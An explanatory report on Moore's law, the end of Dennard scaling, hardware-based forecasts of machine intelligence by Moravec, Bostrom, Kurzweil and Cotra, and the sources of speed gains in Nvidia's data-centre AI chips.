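# Moore's law, the growth of computing power, and the use of AI by corporations and states

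## What Moore's law says and what has been built on it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It is named after Gordon Moore, a physical chemist and co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who published the first version in 1965. At that pace, the number would double thirty times in sixty years, growing by a factor of about a billion.

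Many writers have argued that machine intelligence will rise quickly because computing power does, that powerful companies and governments will exploit the rise, and that machines will eventually improve themselves. Much of this reasoning depends on kinds of growth that Moore never described, such as growth in companies' spending on data centres.

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. A few connected transistors make a logic gate, a circuit that computes a simple function. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. A computer does arithmetic with very large numbers of these gates. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms the transistors and their wiring together. Before chips, engineers had to connect separate parts by hand.

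### Moore's two forecasts

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor at the time, and integrated circuits still had to compete with hand-wired ones. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Beyond a certain number, the cost per component rises again, because the share of chips that work falls as they become more complex. Moore put this lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. It had been doubling every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years.

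Moore had little evidence for his projection. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew his line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him as saying later that he had only wanted to get across that the technology had a future.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into three factors. The most complex chips had gained about 65,000-fold since 1959, which is sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design, because engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate one component from the next. In doublings, the three factors come to roughly 4.3, 5 and 6.6. Moore thought that design cleverness could add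 at most another factor of four. The other two factors alone give about 9.3 doublings over sixteen years, or one every 21 months, which is close to his new forecast of a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore correctly predicted how much the pace would slow, but not when. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, a history of the idea, traces the error to the charge-coupled device, a type of memory chip that Moore expected to sustain the old pace for a few more years. The device failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick also found that transistor density doubled about every 26 months across 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

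No law of physics requires any of these rates. Mollick describes Moore's law as a series of statements that replaced one another as the industry changed, which made the law look more accurate than any single version was. The data were also selective. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he could find no products from those years that came near the limit of what manufacturers could make. That was reasonable for a graph of the limit, but in 1977 Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reprinted it with a label that suggested it covered circuits in general. Mollick thinks this version shaped the public idea of an unbroken trend.

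Manufacturers later began to plan around the doubling. A firm that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years sets its own research budget and production schedule to match, and so helps to bring the doubling about. Mollick calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, though it cannot explain the early years, since Moore said of his 1975 forecast that he did not think anybody was planning a business around it. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, although chip designers report a somewhat slower pace since about 2010. This trend is decent evidence about the next few years if the industry keeps funding it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the costs or the physics change.

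### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

More transistors do not by themselves make a computer faster. For about thirty years, however, computers got faster as their transistor counts rose, because each generation of transistors was also quicker and used less energy.

The theory behind this came from Robert Dennard's group at IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, considered the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips. Suppose that an engineer divides every length in it by a factor κ, divides the voltages by κ as well, and raises by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. Then:

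- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit in the same space.
- Each one switches in 1/κ of the time, so the chip's clock, the signal that paces its operations, can run κ times as fast.
- The energy of one switching event depends on the capacitance (the charge that the circuit stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls to 1/κ and the squared voltage to 1/κ², so the energy falls to 1/κ³.

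The power that a given area of chip draws, and must shed as heat, is the number of transistors times the energy per switch times the clock speed. Scaling multiplies these by κ², 1/κ³ and κ, so the power stays the same. Dennard and colleagues checked the rules by building a conventional transistor and one with κ = 5, and the measured currents and voltages shrank by about the predicted factor. A typical industrial step was κ = 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors and raised the clock speed by 40% for the same heat per square millimetre. If power per unit area had not stayed constant, continually adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

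The 1974 paper noted a weakness in this scaling, which is that a transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and this leakage does not scale down with the rest. Electrons in warm silicon have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that is meant to stop them. The height of the barrier is the threshold voltage, and each reduction of 100 millivolts lets through about ten times as much current, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, the leakage was negligible, but lowering them by 500 millivolts multiplies it by about 100,000. In the early 2000s leakage began to add noticeably to chips' power consumption, and manufacturers largely stopped lowering the threshold. They then had to keep the supply voltage up too, because transistors slow down when the gap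 between the two voltages narrows.

With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only to 1/κ, and the same product becomes κ² × 1/κ × κ = κ². Heat per unit of area then doubles with every generation if the clock keeps speeding up. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a chip, and the fastest processors were already near that figure by then, so designers stopped raising the clock rate. The National Research Council dates this change to about 2004. The speed of a single processor, which the council measured by clock rate, grew about 100-fold per decade before the change and about twofold per decade afterwards. Transistor counts kept rising as before.

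Clock speeds also slowed for a reason other than voltage. During the 1990s designers had raised them beyond what smaller transistors alone would have allowed by cutting the work a processor does in each clock tick, from 60–90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 by 2003–04. This used a great deal of power, and by 2004 there was little more to gain from it, so some slowdown was coming regardless of voltage.

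Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a 2004 Intel Pentium 4, which had about 125 million transistors, with Intel's later 4790K, which had about 1.4 billion, roughly eleven times as many. The newer chip's top clock speed was only slightly higher, at 4.4 billion ticks per second, although earlier forecasts were for 30 billion by 2010. The extra transistors went largely into four processor cores that work side by side and into graphics circuits.

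Parallel processing helps only when a task splits into parts that can run at the same time, and in 2011 the National Research Council knew of no good general method for writing software that way. Neural network arithmetic splits very well, so AI chips could keep getting faster through parallel design after ordinary processors had stalled.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training sets these numbers. The developer runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is using the trained network to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference whenever anyone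 uses it. Researchers also need computing power, here called experimental compute, for trial runs and tests.

This report measures computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate, the number of these operations per second. Many publications, including Our World in Data, write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s completes 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP if it runs at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Ten thousand such chips complete 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Real training runs complete fewer operations because processors spend part of the time waiting for data.

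### Quantities that share the name

People often say "Moore's law" when they mean that computers get faster or cheaper. The popular 18-month doubling time, for example, goes back to David House, an Intel executive who reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double faster than transistor count because chips would have more transistors and each would be quicker. People discussing AI also use the name for at least the quantities below. An AI chip here means a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, such as the data-centre chips of the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

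| Quantity | Definition | What can raise it besides smaller transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Number of switches on one chip (Moore's law proper) | Larger chips, tighter layouts |
| Speed per chip | FLOP/s that one chip can perform | More parallel units, less precise arithmetic |
| Speed per dollar | FLOP/s divided by purchase price | Cheaper manufacture, lower profit margins |
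| Speed per watt | FLOP/s divided by electrical power drawn | Lower voltage, specialised circuits |
| Size of a data centre | Capacity at one site, in H100-equivalents or megawatts | Money, land, electricity |
| World stock of AI chips | Capacity of all AI chips in existence, in H100-equivalents | More factories, more buyers |
| Compute of one training run | Total FLOP used to produce one model | More chips, longer runs, less idle time |

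The last three can grow without any progress in chip technology. A company can double its computing power by buying twice as many chips of the same model.

Publications give growth rates sometimes as a doubling time and sometimes as a factor per year. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a year contains 12/*d* doublings, so

annual factor = 2^(12/*d*).

| Doubling time | Annual factor | Growth over ten years |
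|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 | 32-fold |
| 9 months | 2^1.33 ≈ 2.52 | about 10,000-fold |
| 7 months | 2^1.71 ≈ 3.28 | about 145,000-fold |

A modest difference in doubling time therefore becomes a huge difference over a decade. Mollick equates his 26-month doubling with growth of 31% a year, but the formula gives 38%. The two figures roughly agree only if the 31% compounds continuously.

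When several causes of growth multiply together, their doublings per year add up. Suppose the computing power of a group of machines doubles every 9 months, or 1.33 times a year, and better chips supply a doubling every 24 months, or 0.5 a year. The remaining 0.83 doublings a year, or one every 14.4 months, must come from other causes, most obviously buying more chips. Moore's 1975 analysis separated the causes of growth in much the same way.

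### The argument in three links

The case for rapid change driven by hardware is a chain of three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

1. **Growth in hardware raises machine intelligence.** The difficulty in testing this is that capability also rises with algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods need less training compute to reach the same level. The relevant cases are the forecasts that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom drew from hardware curves, Nvidia's chips, and the training runs of the largest models. The Colossus data centre in Memphis bears on whether the growth can continue. American controls on chip exports to China come close to an experiment: if computing power matters as much as the argument claims, developers who cannot buy the best chips should fall behind.

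2. **Powerful organisations turn that intelligence into deployment.** Owning chips is not the same as using them to any effect. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, is the test for corporations, and the United States government is the test for states.

3. **The process then feeds itself.** AI systems would help to design better chips and better AI systems, which would help with the next round. Progress could then speed up without any added people or computing power from outside the loop, and might run away altogether in the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. The evidence comes from AI systems that design chips, from the share of research that models now do at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and from three published calculations of whether such a loop can sustain itself. Much depends on what limits it. Better software can spread to existing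 chips in days, while a loop that runs through new chips has to wait for factories.

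## Forecasts of machine intelligence from hardware curves: Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The simplest way to forecast machine intelligence from hardware is to estimate the computing power of the human brain and the rate at which computers improve, then extend the curve for computers to find when they will match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was doing this by 1974. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made similar forecasts. Most of the dates the three gave for hardware to reach that power have now passed.

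### Moravec's retina

Moravec needed a piece of the nervous system whose work he could compare with a computer program's, and he chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that it checks about a million small patches of the image for edges or movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for one such check, so matching the retina takes

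10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. That is only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

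Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, or some 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a brain estimate ten times larger would have passed the same test with a fraction of 1/300.

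Scaling up from the retina to the brain is no more certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second by comparing switching in brains and circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

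Moravec also revised his dates. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, concluded that electronics could close a million-fold gap with the brain in ten years, given a large dedicated effort, which never came. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists his later dates for human-level AI as 2010, given in 1988, and 2040, given in 1999. For the hardware alone, the 1998 paper bases its date on when a computer costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough, because he reasoned that nobody would use a supercomputer for work that a person can do. Moravec observed that the doubling time of computer performance fell from 24 months after the war to 18 in the 1980s and 12 in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 10^14 before 2030.

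That date did not depend on the fastest pace of hardware growth. By his figures, AI programs in 1998 ran on machines of about 5 × 10^8 instructions per second, 17.6 doublings short of the goal. If differences in price are ignored, machines would reach the goal in 2015 with a doubling time of 12 months, in 2024 with 18 months and in 2033 with 24 months.

### Counting synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the signals between the brain's neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons), 100 signals per second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. The true value could be far lower because many neurons often fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise.

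Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. At that rate, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. These dates are for the world's best machines, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had such machines to themselves. He thought past growth had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, after which forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically possible.

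Kurzweil collected estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second from the retina, the hearing system and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. He used 10^16 to be conservative. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that this much would be available for $1,000 by around 2020. In his book of the same year, his price curve alone did not reach that point until 2025. He got to 2020 by adding specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet.

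The book is better known for a later prediction, that the "singularity", a profound and disruptive expansion of intelligence, will come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend 10^12 dollars a year on computing. New machines will then add 10^26 calculations per second each year, as much as all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects the singularity, the yearly addition will be a billion times larger. AI Impacts could find no reason why the singularity should require this billionfold increase, or why adding the equivalent of all human brains every year would not already be disruptive.

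| Forecaster | Brain, operations per second | Doubling time | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 12 months in the late 1990s | $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |
| Bostrom | 10^14 to 10^17 | 12 or 18 months | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | About 12 months, shortening | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives a later and more careful estimate, with a range that includes all of these figures. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, rather than how many the brain is "equivalent" to. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 firings per neuron per second, where Bostrom had assumed 100. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, or 10^13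 to 10^17 FLOP/s if each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

Carlsmith also examined the retina method and found both of its steps imprecise. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina does things such as adapting to different lighting and anticipating movement. Neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith is very unsure of this estimate and suspects that the networks use more than the task requires. The factor for scaling up from the retina to the brain ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy.

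The effect of this uncertainty depends on how fast computing power grows. Kurzweil argued that underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 would delay his forecast by only about eight years. A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, so he was assuming one every ten months or less. With a doubling every 24 months, the same error would delay the forecast by twenty years.

### How the hardware dates turned out

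Bostrom's predicted dates for supercomputers held up well. In an October 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which passed his lower bound within the period he had predicted. Supercomputers also passed the upper bound in time. According to Carlsmith, Japan's Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020.

Part of that growth came from higher spending. The United States government had ordered a machine of 3 × 10^12 operations per second for $94 million by the end of 1997, and Fugaku cost about $1 billion. Speed doubled 17 times in just under 23 years, or once every 16 months, which lies between Bostrom's two rates. The tenfold rise in cost accounts for 3.4 of those doublings. Speed per dollar doubled about every 20 months, before any correction for inflation.

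The $1,000 machine is further behind. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, a data-centre AI chip, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, so $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020. That was a tenth of Moravec's target and a thousandth of Kurzweil's, which was due that year. If computing power per dollar doubles every 24 months, it will reach Moravec's target around 2027 and Kurzweil's around 2040. A chip of 10^15 FLOP/s would have to sell for $10,000 to meet Moravec's target and for $100 to meet Kurzweil's. Data-centre chips of about that speed have sold for tens of thousands of dollars. That is at most a few times the price Moravec's target requires, and his forecast has some years left, while Kurzweil missed his target by a factor of hundreds.

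These comparisons favor both, because a chip's FLOP/s figure is its peak rate for one kind of arithmetic, whereas Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer.

### Why the curve outlasted its technologies

Kurzweil extrapolated from a trend that began before the transistor. His curve runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

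Such a succession is possible in computing partly because a chip consists of a huge number of identical simple parts, so halving the area of each part doubles the operations a chip of the same size can perform. Cars have no equivalent, which is one reason their fuel economy does not double every two years. When a technology nears its limits, manufacturers can switch to another that already works in laboratories, as long as customers will pay for more speed. The growth also has to happen at several levels at once, because faster chips are of little use if memory, networks or cooling limit the machine, or if nobody has work for it. Supercomputers met this condition for decades, although their speed depends on many technologies besides the chip.

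This supports Kurzweil's view that growth can continue after one technology reaches its limits. It gives much less support to his dates, because the successor may arrive late or improve more slowly. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over chips within about a decade, yet nearly all chips still use MOSFETs. Kurzweil's path from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 needs 30 doublings in twelve to fifteen years, or one every five or six months. None of the three forecasters had observed computing power per dollar growing that fast.

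### Why the hardware was not enough

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, but Bostrom noted in the same postscript that he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. A machine as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it think, and nobody had such a program.

The forecasters knew that hardware alone would not be enough. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* quotes, Kurzweil expected the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030. He thought the software would come from scanning and modelling the brain, because the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never used these trends to estimate how many years it would take to understand the brain. Bostrom also looked to neuroscience for the software,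 and his "wild guess" was that it would take fifteen years, until 2012. In 2008 he added that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely.

The brain turned out to be a better guide to the amount of computation needed than to the method that eventually worked. Bostrom's paper covers backpropagation, which calculates the adjustments that training makes to a neural network. He judged it adequate for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but thought it scaled badly beyond that. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

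### The critics who put ideas first

In the early 1970s, the usual view in AI was that computers were already fast enough. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than faster computers. Computers at the time performed about a million instructions per second.

Moravec argued that general computing power grew by a factor of 100,000 between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions per second. Computing got cheaper, but AI groups multiplied and their budgets shrank, so they moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing ten thousand. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove long distances on roads.

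Programmers were also moving to programs that learn from examples in those years, so the timing alone cannot show whether hardware or ideas drove the progress. Chess is better evidence of hardware's effect. Computer companies lent their largest machines to chess programs throughout the long stall, and the programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. But Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, and chess rewards brute-force search more than most problems do.

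Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), generalised the point in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge of their subject into their programs. This helped at first, but in the long run these programs were overtaken by general methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that researchers still relied on human ingenuity and had only applied it elsewhere. For example, people designed the structure of the networks that won at image recognition so that an object counts as the same wherever it appears in the picture.

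Brooks is right that somebody has to invent the method that can use the hardware, but this is consistent with Sutton's argument, which is about which inventions last. McCarthy's position was a much less useful guide to where progress would come from than Moravec's curve. Nobody has refuted it, though, because there might be an intelligent program for a 1970s computer that nobody has discovered.

### From running a mind to training one

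Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games against itself in training. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, which is one rough guess at the computation needed to produce an adult mind.

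In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly. One anchor was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. A later account puts this at about 10^45 FLOP, 10^21 times the figure for one human upbringing. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, explains that she spread her probability over the anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected growth in spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

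That now looks late to many forecasters. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate is about 200%, which means the compute needed for a given result halves every 7 or 8 months instead of every 32. Her main evidence was a set of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, in which the halving time was 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because she expected progress on a broad task to be slower than on a narrow benchmark, and she said she had spent the least time on this part.

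By Alexander's figures, the combined inputs to AI, multiplied together, grew about 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises a successor to Cotra's model, gives 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold. With the corrected growth rates, the successor model gives a date of about 2030. Both assessments rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent. The 2030 date is still a forecast, and its agreement with what people in the field currently expect does not validate it.

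*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same year, argues that Alexander is too easy on Cotra. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, but not when one of them is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. The reply applies this objection to the evolutionary anchor, since nematode worms make up most of its total. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected at the time that nobody could get good numbers out of a process they did not understand, and that some new method would probably overturn the calculation first.

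Alexander answers that the anchors at the two extremes cancel out, and that the plausible one in the middle gives nearly the same date by itself. He also sees no change of method since 2020 large enough to break the trend. According to the reply, there was one around 2024, with the discovery that models do better when they use more inference compute on each question. That dispute is hard to settle while nobody knows how much training compute human-level AI requires. Cotra's error is clearest in the growth rates, which are easier to check.

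The old hardware curves alone could have supported only part of the forecast. In the data that Alexander uses, the compute of the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold, or 1.85 and 1.58 doublings. Better algorithms therefore supplied nearly half of the combined doublings. The growth in compute came from larger budgets and longer runs as well as cheaper computation, so better chips supplied only part of the rest.

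## Nvidia's data-centre chips: where faster computing now comes from

Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Their history is therefore the best record of how much hardware improvements have added to computing power. Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. They evolved from graphics processors, which already did thousands of similar calculations at once.

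The table covers four generations. Speeds are peak rates in trillions of operations per second.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| TSMC process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4N | 4NP |
| Transistors, billions | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 |
| 16-bit speed | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Speed in the shortest widely used format | 125 (16-bit) | 624 (8-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 9,000 (4-bit) |
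| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Power, watts | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Price, approximate | $10,000 | $12,000 | $34,000 at launch | $30,000–40,000 |

The 16-bit speeds come from *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024). The 4-bit speed and the bandwidth of the two newest chips come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Transistor counts, manufacturing processes and power ratings come from Nvidia. The prices are rougher, because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its best chips and large buyers negotiate. The A100 price is back-calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for early 2023.

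The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia followed it in 2025 with the B300, which is faster only in 4-bit arithmetic, and began shipping the next generation, Rubin, in August 2026.

### Splitting up the gain

Nearly all the computation in a neural network is the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. An ordinary processor core does one multiplication and one addition per instruction. With the V100, Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores. Each one multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third in a single clock cycle, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

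Matrix instructions save energy mostly by reducing overhead. According to Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, fetching and scheduling an instruction takes about twenty times as much energy as one 16-bit multiplication and addition. A matrix instruction does so much arithmetic that the overhead shrinks to about a fifth of the total. The V100's matrix circuits were four times as fast as its ordinary ones at 16-bit arithmetic. The B200's are 28 times as fast, partly because Nvidia cut back the ordinary circuits to make room.

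Chips also compute faster with shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs simpler circuits, and neural networks tolerate the extra rounding. As a rough rule, halving the length doubles the speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

Nvidia has also put more silicon in each package. The machines that print circuits can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, and the V100 was already close to that limit. For the B200, Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about this size with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one chip.

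From the V100's 16-bit speed to the B200's 4-bit speed is a factor of 72, or 6.2 doublings in seven years. Since the dies are all about the same size, the transistor counts allow a rough division:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Second die in the package | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| More transistors per die | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| More arithmetic per transistor | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4.0 | 2.0 |
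| Total | 72 | 6.2 |

Smaller transistors account for the second row of the table, a little over a third of the doublings. Larger matrix circuits and faster clocks account for the third row. The same gain can also be divided according to electricity use, so electricity is not a separate factor in the table. At 16 bits, speed rose 18-fold while power rose 3.3-fold, so 1.7 of the 4.2 doublings came with extra power and 2.4 came from doing more with each watt. Faster memory does not change the peak speed, but it greatly affects how much of that speed a model can use.

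The step from the H100 to the B200 owed even less to smaller transistors, since TSMC made both with versions of the same process. Peak speed in the shortest widely used format rose from 1,979 to 9,000, or about 4.5-fold:

- The second die doubled it.
- Each die had 104 billion transistors instead of 80 billion, a factor of 1.3.
- Arithmetic per transistor fell to 0.875 of its former level. Some of the new transistors presumably went into things that add nothing to this measure, such as the link between the dies.
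- Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled it again.

The product is 2 × 1.3 × 0.875 × 2 ≈ 4.55. A developer who stays with 16-bit numbers gets only the first three factors, a 2.3-fold gain, while using 1.4 times the power.

In a 2023 talk, Dally gave his own breakdown of a thousandfold gain in inference speed over the previous ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions (chiefly those for matrices), 2.5 to smaller transistors and 2 to sparsity. Sparsity is a feature that skips zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and smaller transistors supplied 1.3 of them, a much lower share than in the table above.

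Part of the difference arises because Dally started before matrix circuits and short formats existed, so his decade includes the largest gains from both. He also seems to have divided the credit differently. Going from 32 to 8 bits is two halvings, which by the usual rule gives a factor of 4, not 16. The larger figure makes sense if he was counting the size and energy of a multiplier, which shrink roughly with the square of the number's length. His figure for smaller transistors may also reflect energy. Transistors per die grew 3.8-fold between the V100 and the H100 alone, but since voltages stopped falling, designers have not been able to run every extra transistor at full speed without drawing more power. The credit can be divided in more than one way, because smaller transistors also made room for the matrix circuits.

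### How fast the chips improve

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent measurement. It fits an exponential curve to each specification of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit. Memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.4 years, and launch prices about every 5 years.

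These rates are well below the one that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has popularised. "Huang's law" refers to a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Without the factor of 4 from the shorter format and the factor of 2 from sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats mainly when the result is used for forecasts, because number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

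Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, but that trend includes a gain that can happen only once. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip rose more than sixfold between 2016 and 2017, when matrix circuits arrived. Earlier studies by Epoch AI treated ordinary and matrix circuits as separate series and found growth of 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them because the two compete for the same space on the chip, which is the right choice for measuring what buyers gained. From the V100 to the B200, the best chip's 16-bit speed doubled about every 20 months. The B300 added nothing to it in 2025, which stretches the average to 23 months. The 23-month figure seems a better guide to the next few years. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves doubt that the long trend will continue, since shorter numbers and extra dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

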